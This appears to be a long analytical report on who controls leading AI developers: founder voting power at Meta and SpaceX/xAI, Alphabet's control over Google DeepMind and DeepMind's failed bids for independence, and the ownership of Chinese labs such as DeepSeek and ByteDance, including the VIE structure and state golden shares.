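Meta's board looks more independent than SpaceX's. In 2026 it classed eleven of its twelve nominees as independent, all except Zuckerberg. Under the ordinary rule Bebchuk describes, seven directors could vote to dismiss him as chief executive. They could also refuse to approve a merger, a share issue or a change to the charter.

But each director serves only until the next annual meeting, when Zuckerberg's votes decide the election. If the board dismissed him, he could elect a new one in less than a year, and he could probably remove the directors sooner. Directors who expect this have little reason to dismiss him. They can't use his pay as leverage either, because he takes a salary of $1 and no bonus or new stock.

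| | Zuckerberg at Meta | Musk at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | 13.5% | 48.4% with unvested shares and options; about 36% without |
| Share of the votes | 60.8% | More than 82% |
| Who can dismiss him as chief executive | The board, which he can then replace | Class B holders, so only Musk |
| Smallest stake that keeps a board majority | About 9% | About 3 or 4% |

Meta's 2026 annual meeting shows how little outside votes count. One proposal asked the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. It got 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Barchart (2026) reports that holders of just over 92% of the voting power took part, and Zuckerberg alone cast about two-thirds of the votes. If he voted all his shares against the proposal, at least three-quarters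 of the other votes must have supported it. By the same method, about half of the outside votes went against one director, John Elkann, who kept his seat.

Meta doesn't publish results by share class, so outsiders have to make estimates like these. A second proposal asked Meta to publish them. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that supported the proposal, argued that the interests of the two classes seem to diverge and that Meta had named no real burden in disclosing the results. The board opposed the request as unnecessary, and the proposal also failed.

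### Who directs Meta's AI work

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs as chief AI officer, joined when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Zuckerberg gave him a great deal of authority over researchers and models, but Wang has no block of votes and no right to keep his post if the two disagree.

He also doesn't control everything his laboratory needs, because a separate team, Meta Compute, works on the company's computing capacity. One of its leaders, Dina Powell McCormick, left Meta's board in December 2025 and joined the management she had been supervising. Zuckerberg presumably settles disputes between the researchers who want computing power and the people who provide it, since he is above both.

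Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, told shareholders that the board had overseen spending on AI talent, the development of frontier models and the financing of infrastructure. He described no plan that the directors had rejected or changed. Zuckerberg himself presented the AI priorities at the annual meeting: better apps and advertising, personal agents, agents for businesses, and AI hardware. He seems to control Meta both formally and in practice.

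At xAI, control in practice matches control on paper just as closely. Musk put the company through two mergers in under a year and remained in charge after all eleven of his co-founders left. The talks over a merger of SpaceX and Tesla are a better test, because the formal rules keep him out of them.

Tesla and SpaceX each set up a special committee of directors, and Musk, who runs both companies, told investors in October that he could not take part in the committees' discussions. "It's an odd kabuki dance," he said, according to International Business Times Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla* relays a Financial Times report in which people close to the talks describe a less strict separation. One called it naive to think that anyone could conceive, negotiate and complete such a deal without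 Musk. Another expected him to settle the leadership of the merged company very quickly, since nobody doubted that the decision was his. All five committee members have long-standing ties to him. The Financial Times's sources are anonymous, and one also insisted that the committees must not let Musk push his own decision through, so the report gives reason to suspect that he controls the process but does not establish it.

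### What has stopped or slowed them

A contract and a lawsuit forced Musk to buy Twitter, which later became part of xAI. He agreed in April 2022 to pay $44 billion for the company, then tried to withdraw. Twitter sued him in Delaware, and he completed the purchase that October, shortly before the case was due to go to trial. Voting power could not get him out of the deal because he was the buyer and Twitter's board was enforcing the agreement.

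Shareholder suits have a weaker record. A Tesla investor with nine shares persuaded a Delaware court to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package, but the state's supreme court reinstated it in late 2025. By then Tesla had moved to Texas, where it now limits such suits to large shareholders. According to Freedom Bunker's *Meet The Five Insiders Negotiating A $3.5 Trillion Tesla-SpaceX Mega-Merger Deal* (2026), other Tesla directors paid $60 million to settle a dispute over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar company that Musk chaired, while Musk went to trial and won. Even so, the threat of a suit seems to affect behavior. Someone close to the Tesla-SpaceX merger talks said the directors were being "super careful" because they expected every text message to come out in court.

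Musk made a similar point in November 2026, when he said he couldn't force SpaceX's shareholders into a bad merger because "I'll obviously get sued". But SpaceX's bylaws make such suits difficult, which makes his point less reassuring.

Tesla's shareholders are a firmer check on the merger. Tesla has one class of stock, Musk holds about 20% of it, and the deal needs yes votes from more than half of all shares, so shares that aren't voted count against it. If his own shares count, he needs yes votes from about three-eighths of the rest. The other shareholders could refuse, but *The Motley Fool* points out that he could offer them a very generous price in SpaceX stock without endangering his voting majority at SpaceX. At October's rough valuations of $2 trillion for SpaceX and $1.5 trillion for Tesla, he would have about 75% of the votes in the merged company if Tesla's shareholders received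 one-vote shares.

Regulators can act against a founder without holding any votes. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's data protection authority objected, and it resumed about a year later. European authorities also fined Meta a record €1.2 billion over its handling of personal data, but that was only about 2% of Meta's costs and expenses for six months at its 2025 rate.

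Investors changed Zuckerberg's course in late 2022 by selling. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day that October as its spending on virtual reality grew, and two weeks later the company cut 11,000 jobs. Meta pays its engineers largely in stock, so a falling price makes them harder to keep, which matters even to someone who cannot lose a vote. The retreat was partial. Meta's virtual reality division, Reality Labs, still accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion.

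Selling by shareholders has had less effect on Musk so far. SpaceX's shares fell sharply in August 2026 after it reported higher AI spending than investors expected. The company's finance chief said heavy spending would continue, and capital spending in the next quarter was nearly three times what it had been a year earlier.

Recruiting is one of the few areas in which people can refuse Zuckerberg or Musk, because money and votes in one company don't give either man control over people who have no need to work there. According to press reports in June 2025, Zuckerberg tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever refused. Zuckerberg then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman testified that, much earlier, they had offered Musk equity in a for-profit version of OpenAI and that he would accept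 it only with control, which they did not give him.

Lenders have little power over either founder's votes. Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million Class B shares as security for debt. If the lender took them all and they became one-vote shares, he would still have about 60% of Meta's votes.

### The case for founder control, and the case against it

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company plan for longer than the stock market would allow. According to Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX*, Musk told The Economist in July that he needed to focus on projects that pay off in five to ten years, and that quarterly results discourage them. Meta's board defends the company's two share classes in similar terms. SpaceX's AI spending partly supports this argument. Investors reacted badly to the spending in August, but in the following quarter the AI division's revenue was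 almost ten times that of a year earlier, and SpaceX made its first profit as a listed company. Much of that money came from renting computers to other developers, including Anthropic and Google's parent company, so it shows that the data centers were a good investment but is much weaker evidence for xAI's own models.

A second argument is that everyone knows who is responsible. OpenAI's directors, staff and largest partner spent five days in 2023 disputing who was in charge, which could not easily happen at SpaceX. One person can also choose caution without asking investors. No shareholder could outvote Zuckerberg if he wanted to hold back a profitable model for a year. Nor could any shareholder outvote him if he wanted to release it against the advice of everyone else in the company, so the decision depends on his judgment, which the voting structure does not improve.

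Responsibility also means less when nobody can act on it. Bebchuk and his co-author Kobi Kastiel accept, for the sake of argument, that Musk is by far the best person to lead SpaceX today. They object that this may not last, and that he can sell much of his stake and keep control while other people bear more and more of the cost of his mistakes. This could go far, since 3 or 4% would be enough to keep his board majority. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected in a letter to SpaceX that voting rights should be proportional to holdings, so that the board answers to all shareholders.

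Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks SpaceX's limits on lawsuits add up to "closing off every possible avenue for shareholders to have any influence at all". That goes slightly too far, because large holders can still pool their shares and anyone can sell. But selling protects only the seller, not people outside the company, who never agreed to the terms of the prospectus and whom a badly run AI developer might harm.

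Musk himself gave a good reason to limit a founder's control when he told Tesla's investors in July 2025 that he wanted enough influence to guide the company, though not enough to prevent his own removal if he were to "go crazy". He has roughly that level of control at Tesla, but more at SpaceX, which now includes xAI. SpaceX's charter also lets him pass Class B shares to family members with all ten votes per share, so his children could one day control the company even though the argument for his control rests on his own abilities.

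## A laboratory inside a parent company: Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs entirely to Google, which belongs entirely to Alphabet. The laboratory has no trust or foundation above it, and Google can legally reverse any decision its leaders make.

Google DeepMind includes an English company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which has its own directors. The company reported in its 2021 accounts that its directors had tried in good faith to promote its long-term success and had considered suppliers, customers and others, as English law requires. But if the directors voted to hold back a model, Google could replace them with people who would release it.

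Google cannot undo everything, though. Its contracts with customers still bind it, and it cannot recall models that the public has already downloaded. According to Pichai, people have downloaded Google's open Gemma models more than 900 million times.

### From Alphabet's shareholders to the laboratory

On April 6, 2026, Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they held 52.7%, although they own less than 11% of the company, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, the public's Class A shares carry one, and Class C shares carry none.

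Neither founder has a majority alone. If they disagreed, Page would need about 48% of everyone else's votes to win and Brin about 52%, so the other shareholders would decide. Their joint majority is smaller than Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. Class B shares become one-vote shares when their owner sells them, and Page and Brin could sell only about 71 million of their 748 million before losing their majority.

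Authority reaches the laboratory in four steps:

1. Page and Brin, voting together, can elect all ten of Alphabet's directors each year and can remove any of them without cause.
2. The board appoints Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, and can dismiss him.
3. Pichai chooses the head of Google DeepMind, who reports to him.
4. The head of Google DeepMind runs the laboratory.

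Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was its chief executive until August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads it as a senior vice president, and nobody has the title of chief executive.

Pichai has a tiny fraction of the shareholder votes, so he cannot protect his job with them, unlike Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Seven of the ten directors are independent, and six votes would be enough to dismiss him. If the founders disagreed, they could then replace the directors. The board's executive committee has no independent members, so only Page, Brin and Pichai can sit on it and use whatever powers the board delegates.

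Other shareholders have little say when the founders agree. According to Boardroom Alpha, the ballot for the June 2026 meeting included proposals for one vote per share and for changes to the board's oversight of AI. The board opposed them, and neither passed.

### The attempts to leave

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. Later press reports said Google promised the founders that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes and that an ethics board would oversee its use. A 2019 magazine investigation reported that a written agreement gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, Google had agreed to give up control of DeepMind's most valuable product as soon as it existed.

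Google has never published the agreement, so it is hard to say who could have enforced it. DeepMind was in a poor position to sue its owner. The founders might have had a claim if they had signed the agreement as the sellers.

The ethics board had a bad start. *Book review*, a discussion of the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, quotes his account of a safety board meeting at SpaceX. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in a single team. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman came as guests and heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, which launched in December 2015 as a rival, and Hassabis was angry that they had used what they heard. It's easy to see why neither DeepMind nor Google would want to repeat the experiment with outside overseers. But without outsiders, the board could not do what the founders had wanted it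 for. By 2021 Google executives made up most of the ethics board that was to review DeepMind's work, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

DeepMind's leaders also tried to change who owned the laboratory. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) recounts their argument that no single corporation should control the kind of powerful AI they were researching. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports Mallaby's account that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward an independent DeepMind, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to release it.

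| Proposal | What it would have changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | People outside Google's management would have had a say over the most powerful systems | Mostly Google executives by 2021 |
| Partial spin-out | DeepMind would have had other shareholders, whose interests its directors could not ignore | Google refused |
| A legal form used by nonprofits | DeepMind would have had no owners, so no company could have bought it or elected its board through shares | Google refused |
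| Independence with Hoffman's $1 billion | Google would have lost its power to give DeepMind orders, and DeepMind would have lost its main source of money | Google refused |

Google ended the talks in April 2021, as The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* describes. DeepMind's managers told staff late that month, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

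Google has not explained its refusal in detail. Fudzilla presumed that Google wanted to keep control of the technology, since Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future. Google had also paid for years of DeepMind's losses, including about £477 million in 2019, and would have been giving away the research just as it became useful.

Alphabet's other decisions support this explanation, because it seems willing to share ownership of related businesses but not of its main AI models. Waymo, its self-driving car company, has outside investors. So does Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that came out of DeepMind in 2021, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 in a round led by Thrive Capital, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). When Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to start a public benefit corporation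 called Discovery Loop, Alphabet became a founding investor. Dean got much of what DeepMind's founders had asked for, but he had to leave Gemini behind.

DeepMind's founders also had little to bargain with. Hoffman's pledge would have covered less than two years of losses at the 2019 rate, and they would also have needed to replace Google's computers. OpenAI's staff, backed by Microsoft, had much more bargaining power in November 2023.

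Independence would not necessarily have made DeepMind more cautious. Mallaby told Axios that the "classic criticism" of Hassabis is that his intense desire to win the race distorts DeepMind's mission. The proposals would have removed Google's control, but Hassabis would probably still have been in charge.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's own AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory and Dean became its chief scientist, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The merger ended whatever separation DeepMind had left, but it also gave Hassabis far more staff and responsibility for Google's most important models. He organized researchers into "strike teams" that shared code and worked toward set goals, a method he learned in the video game industry, according to TBPN Digest's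 *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026).

### Who has run the laboratory since

Hassabis had run research and Gemini since the merger, and the Gemini app since late 2024. But his authority over products was already shrinking in June 2025, when Pichai made Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Kavukcuoglu's new job was to get models into products faster. He reported directly to Pichai in that post, Reuters wrote, but still reported to Hassabis as chief technology officer.

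On August 5, 2026, Hassabis formally became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic. Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams, 9to5Google (2026) reported.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called it the biggest overhaul of AI executives since Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought it meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. Both views can be right. If Peers is correct, control changed in practice before the titles did, which fits the double reporting line of 2025.

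Pichai and Hassabis both described the move as voluntary. Pichai wrote that they had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could concentrate on the future of AGI, according to Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture".

Nothing public shows that Pichai pushed Hassabis out, but the circumstances leave room for doubt. The next flagship Gemini model was months late, and *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google had just lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he put science ahead of near-term revenue, according to Hindustan Times. The episode does show that Pichai could reorganize the laboratory with a memo, without permission from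 a foundation, a trust or a separate board.

Hassabis's new title of chair carries less power than it suggests. The chair of an ordinary company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, and Hassabis advises on models and research. According to Morris, in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on November 30 that he and Hassabis still worked very closely, but conceded that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from leading work on large language models.

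Brin, by contrast, has great influence but isn't among Alphabet's executive officers. The company lists him as an employee and director with a salary of $1. He came out of early retirement because Google's stumbles after ChatGPT frustrated him, and he now works with researchers at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Morris reports that Kavukcuoglu moved there from London in 2025, partly to be closer to him. Kavukcuoglu also credits Brin with giving the AI work more focus, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). In a February 2025 memo that reached the press, Brin urged the Gemini staff to come to the office every weekday and said 60 hours a week was the most productive amount of work.

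Researchers have no formal duty to follow Brin's suggestions. But they work under Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, who answers to a board that Brin sits on and could replace with Page's help. Few people in that chain would lightly refuse him. It is unknown how often he has overruled anyone, and he may rarely need to, since the people around him seem to want the same thing. Page has slightly more votes but plays no comparable public part in the work.

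Pichai decides matters that extend beyond the laboratory. Google's data centers serve its search engine, its cloud customers and the researchers who train Gemini, and he is the lowest-ranking executive with authority over all three. If the cloud business wants chips for a paying customer and Kavukcuoglu wants them for a training run, only Pichai, or someone acting for him, can settle the dispute. Pichai also decides how quickly Gemini goes into products that Google DeepMind does not run. The laboratory's head can argue for more computing power or a later launch but cannot require either.

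### The pledge against weapons

Pichai published Google's AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract. They named four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything whose purpose went against international law or human rights. Pichai added that Google would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. A month later Hassabis and his co-founders signed a public pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

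On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. Hassabis announced the change in a blog post written with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not rule out any kind of product.

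Parul Koul, the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting its employees or the public. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. According to press reports, about 300 DeepMind staff in London sought to join a union that spring, partly because of the change.

Defence work followed in July 2025, when the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That December the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an AI service for military staff with Gemini as its first model. Google DeepMind's leaders had no visible role in either announcement, since government officials made both and Google's cloud business handles such sales.

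These events are poor evidence that Hassabis had de facto autonomy on contested matters. If he had been autonomous and still wanted the 2014 condition on military use, he could have refused to supply models for it, or at least stayed out of the announcement, but he did neither. He may have changed his mind, as the blog post suggests, or he may have judged the argument lost and preferred to shape the wording. If he agreed with Pichai, the episode doesn't show who would have prevailed in a disagreement. Google's win in the independence talks is better evidence, because the two sides openly wanted different things.

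Hassabis does seem to have had wide latitude where Google had no strong view. DeepMind made its predictions of more than 200 million protein structures available to researchers, and that work won Hassabis and Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. Mallaby reports, according to TBPN Digest, that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to compete with the investor Jim Simons. This latitude looks like what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

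### Freedom from investors, and promises that Google can withdraw

Supporters of the arrangement can point to Google DeepMind's financial security. Axios reported that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and was testing advertisements to show investors a path to profit. Google DeepMind does not have to raise funds, list its shares or persuade venture capitalists that protein folding will be profitable. Alphabet can support its research for years out of advertising revenue, and Alphabet's outside shareholders cannot vote to stop it. Google DeepMind could therefore, in principle, delay a dangerous model without running out of cash.

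The protection is weaker than it used to be. Alphabet's capital spending recently made its cash flow negative for the first time, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In October 2026 the company lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day, after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year. They could not outvote the founders, but such a fall affects the many employees who hold stock. Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google, said that working outside a public company left room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest, according to Nolan. He evidently did not think Google's other revenue gave him that room.

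Page, Brin and Pichai have the freedom from investors, and Google DeepMind benefits from it only as long as they want what its researchers want. If they want a faster release, the money that shields the laboratory from the market does not help it resist them.

Critics argue that any promise Google makes on the laboratory's behalf lasts only as long as Google chooses. The record since 2014 supports them. Google executives ended up controlling the ethics board, the ban on military use gave way to Pentagon contracts, and the weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. Nobody outside Google could block any of these changes. At OpenAI, by comparison, California's attorney general at least gets notice before the mission changes. Google can rewrite Google DeepMind's safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, as easily as it could rewrite the weapons pledge.

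A promise that Google can withdraw still has some value. The 2018 principles restrained the company for several years, and breaking a promise loses it some trust among researchers, whom rivals are eager to hire. That did not stop Google from withdrawing its promise in 2025. A binding structure is not always much firmer in practice, as OpenAI's recapitalization showed the same year. However, OpenAI first had to satisfy two attorneys general, while Google could change its principles without outside approval.

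## Founders and the Party-state: the leading Chinese developers

The founders of some leading Chinese AI developers have about as much power over their companies as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have over theirs. Liang Wenfeng owns two-thirds of DeepSeek and controls nearly all its votes. Zhang Yiming controls ByteDance, which owns the chatbot Doubao and created TikTok, though he holds no office there. But even without owning shares, Chinese officials can cancel a company's sale, keep its executives in the country and tell it which chips to buy.

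There is less public evidence about who controls Chinese developers than about who controls American ones. State registry filings show who owns Chinese companies, but rarely what the shareholders have promised one another. DeepSeek, as a private company, has no routine duty to disclose more, according to ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). Some of the best public evidence of its first fundraising came from a luggage maker that had to report an indirect stake of 0.0114%. The Future of Life Institute's comparison describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance at length, but its entries for DeepSeek and Zhipu contain only "For-profit company".

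### Who owns DeepSeek

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had started with two university classmates, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and Liang refused outside money. Corporate records collected by WireScreen showed him holding 84% of DeepSeek and 85% of High-Flyer, and listed Zheng Dawei and Xu Jin among his partners.

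DeepSeek changed its ownership three times in 2026:

1. In April Liang bought all of a new issue of capital, which raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. A partnership that he controls held the other 66%. He was entitled to 84.29% of the company's value and cast 100% of its votes, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.
2. In June the company raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), its first money from outside investors. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*.
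3. In November it raised roughly 100 billion yuan more, and Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%.

Most of the investors hold their stakes in DeepSeek through limited partnerships rather than directly. In these, a general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners supply money and share the gains. ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* traces the November round through the registry. A partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which has 31 outside partners, took 17.4% of DeepSeek. Liang owns 99% of its general partner. Tencent supplied 9.6% of Chengyan's money, which gives it an indirect 1.7% of DeepSeek from that round, but the general partner casts Chengyan's votes.

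The Information reported that DeepSeek's June investors had accepted a five-year ban on selling and no votes. The exception was reportedly China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and got votes and the freedom to sell. Reuters could not verify these terms, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The state fund invested around $150 million, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*, which buys about 0.3% of the company at a valuation above $50 billion.

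ciw.news concludes that anyone doing business with DeepSeek now has two counterparties, Liang and Beijing. That reads a lot into 0.3%. Under China's Company Law, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, as Digital Today notes, so a shareholder acting alone would need more than a third to block one. The fund could have a veto under DeepSeek's charter or a private agreement, but none is public. The exception does show that a state fund could get better terms than Tencent with a tenth of Tencent's money. State ownership was not enough by itself, because China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, came in through Liang's partnership in November like everyone else.

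Liang's 67.4% is just above two-thirds, and he would fall below that threshold if DeepSeek issued more than about 1% more shares to others. The narrow margin matters little as long as he also votes the partnerships' shares. If he and the state fund are the only direct voters, he has more than 99% of the votes. A stock-market listing, which DeepSeek is preparing for 2027, would bring in other direct shareholders. The ownership may already have changed again, since the company registered another change of investors and a charter filing on November 24, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*.

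### Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-ups

Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with DeepSeek's, has one class of shares with one vote each. Hong Kong's stock exchange still treats it as a company with unequal voting rights, according to the cover of its annual filing (Alibaba, 2026). This is because the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers that elects its own members, has the exclusive right to nominate a simple majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting. Removing the nomination right requires 95% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting.

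Unlike Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the Alibaba Partnership cannot elect directors outright. But its members are largely the managers whom the board supervises. In May 2026 Alibaba had ten directors, six of them independent. If the Partnership nominated only the other four, it could add three more whenever it wanted and hold a majority, with seven of 13 seats.

Qwen is a laboratory inside a parent company, like Google DeepMind. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) places the models in a new division, the Alibaba Token Hub Business Group, alongside the applications that use them.

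At ByteDance, Zhang Yiming handed the chief executive role to his college roommate Liang Rubo in 2021 and stepped down as chairman that November. TechNode (2021) put his voting rights at more than 50% but could not tell whether they had changed. Fortune (2024), citing a TikTok court filing, reported that his economic stake was 21%. By March 2025 he had no executive title or board seat, but his supervoting shares still gave him control, according to Osawa and Huang (2025). He can therefore replace the directors who supervise Liang.

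Zhang evidently still uses this power. In July 2026 he told Seed, the ByteDance team that trains its models, not to improve them by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger system. He said the company should "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals", according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. The Paper is a state-backed outlet and relied on sources inside the company, but Liang Rubo confirmed the policy to all staff on August 6 and accepted that ByteDance would fall behind for a while. Zhang also takes part in Seed's main technical reviews, according to HK01 (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

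His motive is disputed. Unnamed sources told The Information that ByteDance's long dispute with Washington over TikTok had weighed heavily on him, according to ITHome's *字节跳动 CEO 梁汝波称坚持自研大语言模型、接受短期落后* (2026). Liang Rubo dismissed talk of outside pressure as speculation and said the company wanted its team to build sound technical foundations, Yicai (2026) reported. On either account, a man who held no office decided how ByteDance trains its models, and Liang, the chief executive, announced the decision.

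Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are younger and have less concentrated ownership than DeepSeek, and they depend more on Alibaba and Tencent.

| Developer | Founders | Known outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai), listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Researchers from Tsinghua University, none with a majority of the votes | Alibaba and Tencent; funds backed by city governments, including those of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu |
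| MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Yan Junjie, who holds supervoting shares | Alibaba, one of the largest; Tencent |
| Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models | Yang Zhilin | Alibaba, which disclosed a stake of about 36% in 2024; Tencent |

Later fundraising has probably reduced Alibaba's share of Moonshot. A minority stake of that size gives Alibaba influence over a company whose models compete with Qwen, though there is no public case of Alibaba using that influence to block a decision.

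Zhipu and MiniMax, the two listed companies, also face pressure from the stock market that DeepSeek so far does not. Shares in each fell about 9% on April 24, 2026, the day DeepSeek released its V4 model, according to 陳 in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*.

### The variable interest entity

China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses. Alibaba and ByteDance took foreign investment by using a variable interest entity (VIE), which Alibaba defines as a company in China that is owned by Chinese citizens or companies they control, and that holds the licences for a website or app. The foreign-owned group controls the VIE by contract and includes the VIE's revenue in its own accounts.

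ByteDance's chain works like this:

1. Investors hold shares in a parent company in the Cayman Islands. One of the earliest was the Chinese affiliate of Susquehanna, an American trading firm.
2. The parent owns, through other companies, a subsidiary in China. Foreigners may own this subsidiary because it does not hold the restricted licences.
3. A separate Chinese company, Beijing ByteDance Technology, holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao. The limits on foreign investment are the reason that Zhang himself held most of this company's shares in 2020, according to The Wire China's *Who Really Owns ByteDance* (2020).
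4. Contracts tie the licence company to the subsidiary. In the usual arrangement, the licence company pays out its profit as service fees, and its registered owners pledge their shares to the subsidiary, give it their votes and promise to sell to whomever it chooses.

ByteDance has not published its contracts, so the fourth step is based on those that listed companies use. If the licence company earns 100 million yuan, the subsidiary can bill it for nearly all of that and pass the money up to the Cayman parent, which receives the profit without owning the licence company.

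The foreign shareholders' claim is weak at the fourth step. Shareholders with 60% of the Cayman parent own 60% of a company that controls the licences only through contractual promises by a few Chinese citizens. If one of those citizens breaks a promise, the subsidiary must usually ask a Chinese court or arbitrator to enforce a contract rather than return property it owns. Chinese officials could also rule that the contracts unlawfully evade the ownership limits.

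In 2011, Yahoo, then Alibaba's largest shareholder, disclosed that the payment company Alipay had passed to a firm controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma had ended the contracts that tied Alipay to the group. He said China's central bank would license only a Chinese-owned company. Yahoo and SoftBank, another big shareholder, negotiated compensation but did not get Alipay back.

A VIE also strengthens a founder against his investors. They might outvote him at the Cayman parent, but he or his colleagues would still be the registered shareholders of the licence company. According to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, foreign investors' share of ByteDance does not give them a similar share of control.

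DeepSeek has less need for such a chain because its known shareholders are Chinese. In November 2026 it expanded its registered business to include value-added telecom services, which companies like ByteDance provide through VIEs.

### What officials can order, and how

#### Special management shares

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state holding that carries a board seat or a veto. In April 2021 the company that holds ByteDance's licences sold a 1% stake to WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology. According to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021), three state bodies own the buyer: a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; China Media Group, the national broadcaster; and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. The buyer could name one of the company's three directors and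 chose Wu Shugang, a Party official from the Cyberspace Administration. The two sides had reportedly agreed on the deal in late 2019.

The state paid 2 million yuan ($308,770) for the stake, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price valued the licence company at about $31 million, when the ByteDance group was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The state was evidently buying the board seat rather than a share of the profits.

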